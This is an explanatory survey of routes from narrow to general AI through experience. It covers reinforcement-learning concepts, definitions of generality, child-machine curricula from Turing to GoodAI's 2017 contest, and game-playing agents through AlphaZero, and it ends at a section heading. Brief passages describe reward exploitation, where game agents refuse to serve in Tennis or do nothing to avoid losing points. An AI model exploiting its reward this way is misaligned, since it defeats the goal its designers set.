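# From Narrow to General AI Through Experience: Proposals, Experiments and Tests

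## What counts as experience, and what counts as general

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is software, such as a chess program or spam filter, that does a fixed set of tasks and usually needs human reprogramming when the task changes even slightly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can handle many kinds of task, including kinds its makers did not foresee. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). Goertzel popularised it by putting it on the cover of a book in 2005. There is still no agreed, precise definition of AGI. Goertzel thinks this matters little, because biologists have no precise definition of life either and still study viruses.

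Some researchers think the way to get from narrow to general AI is through experience, in which a system acts, observes the results and adjusts. Others think recorded human knowledge, especially text, is a faster route. The two groups often mean different things by "experience" and "general", so it helps to define both terms first.

### The loop

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to obtain more reward. An agent makes the decisions, and its environment is whatever it acts on and observes, such as a game, a proof checker, a computer or a robot's surroundings. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. For an agent that repairs software, the observation might be some code and an error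 message, the action an edit, and the reward 1 if the program's tests pass and 0 if they fail.

Experience is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards in an agent's own interaction with an environment. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, uses the word in this sense. Sutton put it more plainly in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "You do things, you see what happens, and that's what you learn from."

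The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed and done so far. Past observations and actions matter because a single observation rarely shows the environment's full condition, which researchers call its state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a website-browsing agent that sees one tab at a time and has to infer the rest from what it saw before. In agents built on a large language model (a neural network that has learned to predict text), the policy is the network itself, and most of the actions are pieces of text.

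The reward sets the goal, so designing it takes care. A chess program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces while losing games.

### Return, value and the temporal-difference update

An agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, and the same reward ten steps later counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever would add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

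The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy, and a value function gives the value of every state. A state's value can be very different from its immediate reward. In chess, a position with an extra queen earns no reward, since the only reward comes at the end of the game, but its value is high.

Agents have to learn values by correcting guesses. One way is to play to the end, see what the return was, and move the earlier estimates towards it. The temporal-difference update, which Sutton helped to invent, corrects each estimate one step later, using the next estimate as a stand-in for the outcome:

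V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of the state the agent has just left, V(s′) is the estimated value of the state it has reached, r is the reward it received on the way, and α (alpha) is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose V(s) = 5, V(s′) = 10, r = 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The part in brackets, the error, is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, so the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4. The agent has learned something without receiving a reward, because the state it reached was better than its old estimate implied.

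A textbook chapter, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, illustrates the difference with a drive home. A commuter leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes, gets stuck behind a truck, and arrives after 23. A learner that waits for the outcome finds a single error of 8 minutes on arrival, while a temporal-difference learner starts correcting its estimates during the drive. Ten minutes after the exit, the commuter is still behind the truck and expects to need another 10, so the estimate at the exit should have been closer to 20, an error of 5. Ten minutes later, the commuter turns into the home street with 3 minutes to go, so the estimate behind the truck should have been 13 minutes instead of 10, an error of 3. The last estimate is correct, and the errors of 5, 3 and 0 add up to the same 8 minutes.

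Learning from changes in its own predictions lets an agent work towards a distant goal. In Sutton's chess example to Patel, taking a piece raises the player's prediction of winning, and that rise reinforces the move immediately, before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same mechanism would work for someone building a company over ten years.

Li and colleagues describe Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method for training language models that doesn't need a value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. This saves the memory and computation that a separate value network would need.

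### World models

A world model is a learned predictor of what will follow from an action. An agent that has one can compare moves by their predicted results before acting. Researchers use the term loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict actions and observations together, and adds that even a policy with no separate world model may contain an implicit one.

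There is a theorem behind that last remark. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue chains of up to n sub-goals ("reach this state, then that one") and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They offer it either-or goals and watch which option it goes for. From those choices alone they can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

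√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition happens half the time, its probability can be estimated to within 0.1 from the behavior of an agent that performs perfectly on chains of 51 sub-goals. The estimate is still within about 0.14 if the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one. Richens and colleagues also proved that the behavior of an agent that aims only at the very next state yields no useful estimate. So an agent needs knowledge of consequences to achieve a wide range of long goal chains, but not to achieve a wide range of immediate goals.

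The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent sees in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption and also covers less general agents. Neither result gives a reason to prefer experience over human data, because the theorem holds however the agent was trained.

### Kinds of experience

Researchers have proposed at least five kinds of experience as a basis for general AI, and these differ considerably in cost and in how much of the world they cover.

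Self-play trains an agent against copies of itself. In chess or Go, games are very easy to simulate, the rules determine who won, and the opponent improves as fast as the agent does. But the agent only gets experience of the game itself.

Some researchers seek variety by generating many environments instead of using one. The builders of *Player-1* (2026), a game-playing agent, looked for skills that many video games require and made synthetic training tasks in five families: aiming, combat, driving, navigation and operating an interface. They randomised the colours, the camera, the layout and how the controls respond. The reward comes from changes in the game score.

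Checkable digital tasks have results that a program can mark right or wrong, such as a formal proof or code with tests. In language model research, work on these tasks overlaps heavily with work on self-play. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) surveys self-play studies and finds them concentrated in such domains, with little on creative writing or inventing scientific hypotheses, where judgements of quality are subjective.

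Physical interaction means a robot handling real objects. Trials take time, can break things, and cannot be reset with a keystroke. Zhu therefore wants robots to draw on passive video as well, which shows how things move. Recordings that include the robot's own actions also show what the robot did to cause the movement.

A lifelong stream is one continuous sequence of experience, with no resets to divide it into episodes. Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, because of what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation of it needs constant updating.

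Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) point out in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that even a simulator with many adjustable settings offers experience only within the domain its designers had in mind. They separate exploration within an environment, which finds better solutions to a given problem, from exploration across environments, which finds new problems. They argue that reinforcement learning has mostly explored within environments. Sutton and the builders of generated worlds disagree about whether exploring across environments requires the real world or only a better generator of worlds.

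### Human data, and why it is not the opposite

Human data are text, images and demonstrations that people have produced and that a system learns from without acting. Language models get most of their breadth from such data in pretraining, when they learn to predict human text. The practical difference from experience is in the feedback, because pretraining only compares a model's guesses with a fixed record, while an agent in an environment can observe the effects of its mistakes and learn to recover from them.

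Silver and Sutton note that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". A dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, but that experience includes its dealings with people. Silver and Sutton object to reward based on a person's prior opinion, such as the score an expert gives a cake recipe after only reading it. A person can also give what they call a grounded reward, which measures the consequences of an action, by eating the cake and reporting whether it was good.

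Working systems mix experience with human data. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. The agent in *SIMA 2* (2025), which follows instructions in virtual worlds, learned first from human data and then by trial and error on tasks with automatic checks. Contractors proposed most of those tasks after exploring a game from a random starting point. Arguments about "experience versus human data" are therefore usually about how much of each to use and which should come first.

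### Three meanings of "general"

Sometimes "general" describes an algorithm. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned Atari games by trial and error with one method, but each game needed its own training run. Patel, passing on a point from Toby Ord, called it a general framework for training specialised players. Sutton replied that its designers were not trying to make one agent for all the games, and that the method does not rule one out.

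Sometimes "general" describes one trained system that does many tasks. Zhu formalises this as finding a single policy that takes the task as an input and earns the highest average reward across environments and tasks. Language models are the familiar example, since the same network writes verse and summarises legal documents. Goertzel criticised the models of 2023 as "closed-scope", meaning that their range was enormous but fixed in advance by the contents of the internet.

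Sometimes "general" describes a system that quickly learns tasks it has never seen. François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Part of the appeal is that this speed can be measured. The same paper objects that an older definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, covers every computable environment, a range no one could ever test.

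A system can be general in one of these ways and not in the others. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-step scale that runs from mastery of a single task to the full range of human cognitive work. A player trained on one game with MuZero's method is on the bottom step, however widely the method applies. A system could also reach a high step just by covering many tasks and still be slow to learn anything new.

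### Comparing two agents

Jiang and colleagues ask only whether one system is more general than another. They call model A more general than model B, relative to a set of tasks, if and only if A performs above a threshold on more of the tasks than B does and at least matches B on every other task where B meets the threshold.

Take two imaginary agents, Alder and Birch, five tasks marked out of 100, and a threshold of 60.

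| Task | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | 70 | 65 |
| Repairing code | 80 | 80 |
| Translating a letter | 65 | 40 |
| Booking a journey | 62 | 30 |
| Folding laundry | 10 | 20 |

Alder passes four tasks, including the two that Birch passes, and does at least as well as Birch on those two. Alder is therefore more general. Birch does better at laundry, but that doesn't count because both agents fail at it.

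If Birch scored 95 at chess, Alder would still pass four tasks to Birch's two but would no longer match Birch at chess, so neither agent would be more general than the other. If the threshold were then raised to 75, Birch would come out ahead, passing chess and code while Alder passed only code. The definition is exact, but its result depends on which tasks someone chooses beforehand and what score they count as a pass.

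Jiang and colleagues define an "increasingly general intelligence" as a system that keeps improving by this measure, and they claim that such a system will eventually overtake any that does not. That claim needs a further assumption, because Alder could keep adding tasks for years and never overtake Birch if it never caught up at chess.

### What makes practice spread

A system can come to pass more tasks in two ways. Its makers can add tasks to its training one at a time, or practice on some tasks can improve its performance on others it never practised, which researchers call transfer. Adding tasks one at a time looks hopeless because people care about so many tasks, and many of them do not exist yet. So the case for learning from experience, like the case for learning from text, depends on what makes transfer happen.

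Detecting transfer requires held-out tasks, which are used only for testing. Without them, a high score may show only that training covered a wide range of tasks. *SIMA 2* therefore kept whole game worlds out of its trial-and-error training.

The sources offer some possible answers. *Player-1* relies on skills that many games share, while Jiang and colleagues rely on a steady supply of problems at the edge of what the agent can already do. Sutton thinks the field has no good answer yet. "We're not seeing transfer anywhere", he told Patel in 2025. He argued that when a trained network generalises well, that is because researchers tinkered until it did, not because of anything in the learning algorithm itself. Patel brought up language models that had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad mathematics. Sutton answered that when only one solution fits all the problems, finding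 it does not count as generalising, and that nobody knows what those models had already seen.

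## Plans to raise a machine like a child, 1948 to 2017

In childhood, practice on one task improves performance on others, though nobody knows for certain why. A child who has learned to talk finds it easier to learn to read, and can then learn many other things from books. From the late 1940s, researchers drew up plans to teach machines in a similar way, with a curriculum, an ordering of tasks in which easy ones prepare the machine for harder ones.

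### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing discussed the education of machines in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He defined an "unorganised machine" and suggested that the cortex of a human infant is one. Rewards and punishments would gradually organise such a machine. One of his designs had separate inputs for pleasure and pain. When the machine had no rule for a situation, it chose an action at random and kept the choice provisionally. A pain signal erased all the provisional choices, and a pleasure signal made them permanent.

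Turing (1950) gave his reasons for educating a machine in the paper that introduced the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. He doubted that a machine would need more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion), but he wanted a faster method.

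Turing's alternative was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He thought an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped the state at birth was simple enough to program easily, and compared a child's brain to a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Teaching the machine, he assumed, would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He expected the first child machine to be poor, so an experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution but thought it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

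Turing used rewards and punishments in much the same way as modern reinforcement learning does. A reward makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment makes them less likely. He also saw that this method is limited because each signal carries very little information. Conveying a text of 1,000 characters, each of which could be any of 32 symbols, takes 5,000 yes-or-no answers, so a teacher who could only reward and punish would have to do so 5,000 times. Turing therefore wanted separate "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher would first use rewards to train the machine to obey orders in some language, and would then need far fewer rewards because the orders would carry the information.

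Turing taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He did not settle whether a machine should start with something abstract like chess, or have the best sense organs money can buy and learn English from people pointing things out and naming them. He thought researchers should try both.

### Creatures, robots and general learners

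Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that evolution took most of its time to produce animals that could move around and react to their surroundings, and that language and reasoning then appeared quickly. He concluded that moving and reacting were the hard part, and proposed that researchers start with simple but complete creatures, put them in ordinary surroundings, and add abilities in layers. In one robot, the first layer avoided collisions, the second made the robot wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. The lower layers kept working when a new one was added.

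Brooks's creatures had experience only in a weak sense, because the engineers did most of the learning as they designed each layer, tested it in the world and fixed whatever failed.

Juyang Weng and colleagues wanted the robot itself to learn. Their 2001 article, *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, starts from the usual procedure, in which a person studies a task and then writes a program for it. They proposed writing a "developmental program" before anyone knows which tasks the robot will face. The program would suit a particular body but no particular task, and the robot would develop by sensing and acting, with people teaching it along the way. Researchers call this line of work developmental robotics. (The robot learning of the 2020s relies much more on recorded human data.)

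Peter Voss, an entrepreneur, cared less about the body. In *Essentials of General Intelligence* (2002) he distinguished having knowledge from being able to acquire it, and argued that only the second makes a system general. A program with a huge store of facts would still be unable to handle a subject that nobody had entered. Voss wanted to build a core set of learning abilities that work in any domain and let the system acquire knowledge and skills by itself.

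### A landscape borrowed from child psychology

By the 2000s there were many routes and no agreed way of comparing them. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to supply one, building on a workshop at the University of Tennessee in 2009. They drew a chart with child development on both axes. The vertical axis has the four stages of the psychologist Jean Piaget:

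- sensing and moving (birth to 2 years)
- forming mental images and using language (2 to 6)
- basic logic and number (6 to adolescence)
- reasoning about hypothetical cases (adolescence onwards)

The horizontal axis comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the social side of development. It runs from turning speech into silent thought, through doing with help what one cannot yet do alone, to using cultural tools such as books and calculators.

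They placed scenarios on this chart, each combining an environment with a set of tasks. In one, a machine learns from the picture, the sound and the score to play many video games, including games its developers have never seen. Others are a preschool for robots or virtual characters, the reading curriculum of a primary school, retelling stories as films and films as stories, and attending a real high school class through an on-screen character. The hardest physical scenario is the Wozniak test, in which a robot must walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. It is named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever do this. In the far corner is the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's goal of a machine that can learn most of the jobs people do for pay.

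In one preschool task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, the agent has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. The right answer is the red box, and an agent that only keeps track of the ball will get it wrong.

Adams and colleagues also listed 14 areas of competence, such as memory, social interaction and reasoning. They suggested that a system doing well on tasks from 25% of these areas, in several scenarios, would show "interesting" progress. At 50% its makers could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were almost there. This measure is loose because it gives every area the same weight and lets whoever writes the tasks decide what counts as "doing well". Adams and colleagues knew that someone could pass a long list of tasks by joining many narrow programs with a switch to pick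 the right one. They hoped that broad families of tasks, many of them about learning itself, would discourage this.

They deliberately did not specify the order in which a system should acquire the competences. Developmental roboticists start with perception and movement, while researchers who favour logic start with language and inference, so any fixed order would have favoured one camp. They also let researchers postpone hard parts such as vision, even by having a person stand in for the missing ability. These concessions were sensible for a group that wanted everyone to take part, but they removed most of the developmental theory. A system could, for example, do well in the school scenario without having learned anything in the preschool one.

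### A teacher, a learner and an apple

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), by Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni of Facebook's AI research laboratory, was much more specific about what should build on what. It describes a simulated "kindergarten" made entirely of text. A Learner, the system in training, exchanges messages with a Teacher, a simple script that sets tasks and gives rewards of 1 or −1. The Learner can also send commands to the Environment, a grid of cells with walls, water and objects such as pears and mugs.

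In the first part of the curriculum, the Learner has to find regularities in a stream of bits and earn rewards by repeating characters, then words. The later steps are roughly as follows.

| What the Learner must master | Example of an order | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a command | "give order: I move" | A valid command that reaches the Environment |
| Linking words to effects | "move, turn right and move" | The movement itself, so a wall in the way delays the reward |
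| Using categories | "pick an object" | Picking up whichever object is there |
| Breaking an order into steps | "find an apple" | Completing the whole sequence |
| Asking for help | "ask me how to find an apple" | Asking, then following the directions |
| Combining skills | "find somebody who will trade two apples for a banana" | Reaching the final goal |

The first lesson on commands shows how little the Learner starts with. The Teacher asks it to send the command "I move" to the Environment. The Learner produces random characters, addressed first to nobody, then to the Teacher, then to the Environment, and gets no reward. Eventually it copies the Teacher's whole message, including the unnecessary opening words. The Environment picks out the command, the Learner moves, and it gets a reward. On a later try the Learner sends only the command and gets the same reward sooner. Since it aims to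 maximize its average reward over time, it should come to prefer the shorter message.

Later the Teacher gives names to sequences. It orders "move and move", the Learner moves twice and earns its reward, and the Teacher says this is called "move two times". Then the Teacher gives only the new name, and the Learner must move twice again. After a similar lesson on "three times", the Learner should be able to turn left three times with little or no extra training.

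The lesson on finding an apple works the same way, but one example is not enough. The Teacher orders "move and look", and the Learner sees grass. The Teacher repeats the order, the Learner sees an apple and earns its reward, and the Teacher says that this is called "find an apple". The Learner could take the phrase to mean moving and looking twice, or moving and looking until an apple appears. Lessons with apples at other distances rule out the first reading. Once the Learner understands the phrase, it only needs to add the command to pick up the apple to get one.

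Mikolov and colleagues expected this reuse of skills to build up, so that later tasks would need less coaching even though they were harder. They did not want Learners to memorise answers, because a table of answers soon becomes unmanageable. Four basic commands give 16 possible sequences of two steps but more than a million of ten. They would test a Learner by counting how many new tasks it solved in a fixed time, with mistakes along the way counting against it. The test would include things missing from the practice world, such as buying and selling, or a Teacher who speaks a new language. Like the Alberta Plan, a later research programme, their proposal had no separate training phase.

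Mikolov and colleagues compared their plan with Turing's, but wrongly said that he expected people to program most of the child machine. They cited his figure of sixty programmers working for fifty years, which was his estimate for programming an adult mind directly, the method he wanted to avoid. The real differences between the plans are smaller. Turing was undecided about building in a system of logic, while Mikolov and colleagues wanted to start with almost nothing. Their first teacher would also be a program instead of a person.

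In the early 1970s Terry Winograd wrote a program that discussed and moved blocks in a simulated, text-based world, but its knowledge was hand-written and the approach did not scale to real situations. Mikolov and colleagues answered that their own world was for teaching a machine how to learn, and that people would take over from the script afterwards. They accepted that researchers using a toy world might overrate whatever happens to matter in it.

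### Five stages from Prague

Marek Rosa, the founder of a video-game studio in Prague, used $10 million from that business to start GoodAI, a company that aimed to build human-level AI. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) treated intelligence as a search for solutions and skills as whatever narrows the search. A newborn told to get to the airport would almost never find a way because there are far too many things to try, but a child who can already walk and open doors has a much smaller problem. They called building up skills step by step gradual learning, and added guided learning, in which a teacher chooses what to learn next.

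Their roadmap has five stages:

- Stage 0 comes before anyone writes code.
- In stage 1 the machine has learned nothing, but has a few built-in abilities, above all the ability to acquire and reuse skills.
- In stage 2 it learns simple general skills by imitating a teacher who corrects its errors, and does little exploring of its own.
- In stage 3 most of the feedback comes through language, and the machine explores more, guided by the skills it has.
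- In stage 4 it matches most people on most tasks and goes on improving itself.

Rosa and Feyereisl counted even chess as an open problem, because skills have to build on one another. Programs played it very well, but none had learned it by building on simpler skills.

Rosa and Feyereisl published objections to their own plan, including a serious one. A child who learns to walk first may never discover flying, even if flying would be better, because it will always solve the problem by walking. A curriculum speeds up the search for solutions by ruling some out, and its designers may rule out the wrong ones. They also had no guarantee that a machine would keep behaving sensibly once its teachers stopped giving rewards.

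The plans differed in what they carried forward and in how anyone would know that it had worked:

| Plan | What should carry over | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Obedience to orders in a language, which makes further teaching cheaper | Compare how well different child machines learn; finally, the imitation game |
| Brooks | Working layers of behaviour | Let the creature loose in ordinary surroundings |
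| Weng and colleagues | Whatever the robot has learned through its own body | Tasks unknown to the programmers |
| Adams and colleagues | Left to each research group | Share of competence areas covered, across scenarios |
| Mikolov and colleagues | Named skills in long-term memory, ready to combine | New tasks solved in a fixed time |
| Rosa and Feyereisl | General skills that narrow later searches | Tasks in the roadmap, and a public contest |

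### The contest of 2017

GoodAI launched the contest, the General AI Challenge, in February 2017. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, turned the idea of gradual learning into two conditions. Let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be tasks of increasing difficulty. An agent learns gradually if

steps on T₃ after learning T₁ and T₂ < steps on T₃ without them

and it avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities while learning new ones, if

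steps on T₂ after also learning T₃ ≤ c × steps on T₂ before learning T₃

An agent that needs 10,000 steps to learn T₃ from scratch but only 4,000 after learning the first two tasks meets the first condition. If it then needs 600 steps on T₂, where it previously needed 500, it meets the second condition for any c of at least 1.2. The definition describes c only as "some constant of the agent", so a large enough c would allow almost any forgetting. Feyereisl and colleagues admitted that meeting the first condition does not prove gradual learning, but they thought it good enough evidence.

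The agents worked in a text environment built on Mikolov's. At each step an agent received one byte of data and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and sent one byte back. The more advanced tasks involved simple grammars. For example, an agent might have to decide whether a string of characters followed a rule. Easier tasks taught the skills needed for these. An agent passed a task by solving several examples in a row quickly enough, and the environment then moved it to the next task without signalling the change. The final tasks were secret so that agents could not rely on ready-made answers. The winner would be the agent that finished the secret curriculum in the fewest steps within a 24-hour limit.

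*Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reports that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but only 13 entries arrived, and eight of those were working agents. The best agent completed close to 25% of the tasks, according to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*. GoodAI did not award the main prize, and the jury, which included Mikolov, did not choose a winner for the best idea either. The jury split a $7,000 second prize among four finalists: a former astronaut, a software engineer, a physicist and a computer scientist.

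Rosa promised to continue the gradual learning round in 2018. That year's round, held from January to May, was a call for ways to prevent a dangerous race to build AI, according to GoodAI's *Round results*. GoodAI's *General AI Challenge*, a later summary of the project, lists only those two rounds.

### Why no system climbed far

The other plans had mixed results. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners, but nobody reached anything like human ability by adding layers of behaviour. Developmental robotics became a small research field with its own conferences. Adams and colleagues ended their paper by asking others to write the detailed tasks and measures.

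The main trouble was that the roadmaps described the teaching in some detail but did not specify the learner. Mikolov and colleagues said they had no concrete proposal for the learning machine. They knew it would need a long-term memory that stores skills and combines them, and that existing methods lacked one. Rosa and Feyereisl listed what to transfer, when and how among their unsolved problems. A curriculum that teaches useful skills in a useful order does little for a learner that can't keep and reuse them.

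Starting from almost nothing made this worse. Turing's more efficient channel of communication only helps a machine that already understands some language, and until then it has to learn from rewards alone. Some entries in the 2017 contest used all 24 hours of their computing time on the first task. Feyereisl and colleagues had warned that their grammar tasks were simple for an educated human but "tremendously complex" for an agent without human assumptions. Children do not start blank, and Mikolov and colleagues noted that a machine would have to make up for human evolution as well as childhood, which is a bigger job than Turing had hoped.

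The contest is still weak evidence against the general idea of raising a machine in stages. It drew eight agents in six months, and one finalist, who heard about it two months before the deadline, built his in about 150 hours of spare time. GoodAI thought some of the difficulty came from its own design of the contest, including an awkward interface and too little time on some early tasks. The result mostly shows that the methods these entrants had in 2017 were inadequate for the contest's tasks.

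Mikolov and colleagues had put learning from large amounts of text near the end of the curriculum, after the Learner had mastered a simple language through rewards, whereas later language models started with text. The staged plans also needed people to write every lesson, and nobody had a reliable way to tell which lesson should come first. Video games, one of the scenarios in the 2012 landscape, avoided much of that work because they came with scores and many already got harder as the player improved.

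## Games as a ladder, 2013 to 2020

Games were a convenient source of experience for training agents. A computer can run thousands of copies of a game at once, much faster than a person could play, nothing breaks when the agent loses, and the score or final result provides a ready-made reward. Because games vary widely, it seemed reasonable to hope that an agent could progress from one game to many, and from there to general ability. OpenAI, a research laboratory founded in December 2015, made solving "a wide variety of games using a single agent" one of its early technical goals.

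### The Atari collection

Most of this work relied on a collection of games from the University of Alberta. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) argued that a handful of made-up test problems can't show general competence, because researchers end up fitting their methods to those problems. They wanted games that were varied, interesting enough to resemble situations an agent might face in practice, and made by other people, so that the researchers' biases stayed out of the design.

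The Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, was well suited to testing agents. It had more than 500 games, including shooters, puzzles and sports, and its hardware was simple enough for a modern computer to imitate in software. At each step the agent sees the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses one of 18 joystick inputs. Its reward is usually the change in the score. The original console showed 60 frames a second and the software can run up to 6,000, so an agent can play up to 100 hours of a game in one hour.

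An agent could learn the wrong behavior even from a clear score. In Tennis, an agent that refuses to serve can keep a game going forever, so the software lets researchers end a game after a set number of frames. In that game and two others, the learning agents that Bellemare and colleagues tested did worse than a program that did nothing, because doing nothing avoided losing points.

Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others. One method, which picked out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five and much worse on the rest. The held-out games showed whether a method worked across many games, but not whether an agent could carry its skill from one game to another, because each agent learned each test game from scratch.

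The learning agents beat simple baselines, such as pressing buttons at random, in 40 of the 55 games. Two search programs, which could try out moves in a copy of the game before choosing one, together beat both the learners and the baselines in 49 games, but they took around 15 seconds to choose each move.

### One algorithm and 49 networks

The Alberta learners relied on people to decide what to extract from the screen, such as which colours appeared in which area. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, gave the screen images directly to a neural network instead. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) calls the method deep Q-learning. The network estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can from then on. Training moves each estimate towards

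r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available in the next state)

This is the temporal-difference update again, with the same r and γ but with values for actions instead of states.

Successive frames of a game look almost the same, so a network that trains on them in order learns badly. DeepMind's agent stored its experience and trained on random samples of it. Results were much worse without this method, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

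The version that DeepMind published in *Nature* in February 2015 played 49 Atari games with one algorithm and one set of settings. To compare games with very different scoring, DeepMind put the results on a common scale:

100 × (agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

The human was a professional games tester. If random play scores 200 in some game, the tester scores 5,200 and the agent scores 4,200, the agent gets 80%. (Researchers later used the Atari games in such different ways that Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, raised concerns about how they evaluated agents.)

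DeepMind used the same general algorithm for all 49 games but trained a separate network for each, so the network that played Pong used nothing learned from Space Invaders.

### What AlphaGo's successors did without

Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) offered an even clearer reward than Atari games did. Between 2016 and 2019 DeepMind built four programs for such games, each needing less human help than the one before.

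| Program | Learned from human games | Design specific to Go | Rules built into the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | Yes |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | No |

Chess programs had long judged positions with formulas written and refined by experts. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, nobody managed this for Go because the game was too subtle. Go programs had to learn to judge positions instead. AlphaGo, which beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from databases of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, starting with random moves.

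### The self-play loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero learns. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability, p, for each possible move and a value, v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Training repeats the following steps.

1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play into the future until it reaches a position it has not examined yet, and the network evaluates that position.
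2. The program counts how often the simulations tried each possible move, and turns the counts into a new set of probabilities, π.
3. It picks a move at random according to π. The same network plays both sides.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that v comes closer to z and p comes closer to π.
6. The updated network plays the next games.

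The simulations have to balance moves that look good against moves that they have barely explored. The rule for this, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues spell out in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), is to try the move with the highest value of, approximately,

Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the simulations have tried it, and N is the number that have tried any move from this position. Suppose N is 100 and the network gives two moves the same probability, 0.3. One has an average result of 0.60 after 59 tries, so it scores 0.60 + 0.06 = 0.66. The other has an average of 0.50 after 9 tries, so it scores 0.50 + 0.38 = 0.88, and the next simulation tries it. As simulations try a move more often, its second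 term shrinks and its average result matters more.

In step 5, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. Say the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the 800 simulations tried them 600, 160 and 40 times, so that π is 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The second part is then 0.84, and it would fall to 0.69 if the network's probabilities matched π exactly. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

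Search makes this work. A network's initial assessment of a position is usually worse than the assessment it reaches after 800 simulations, so the network can learn from the later one, which gives the next search a better starting point. The result of each game provides a check, because a network that misjudges positions will predict the wrong winners.

### From one game to three

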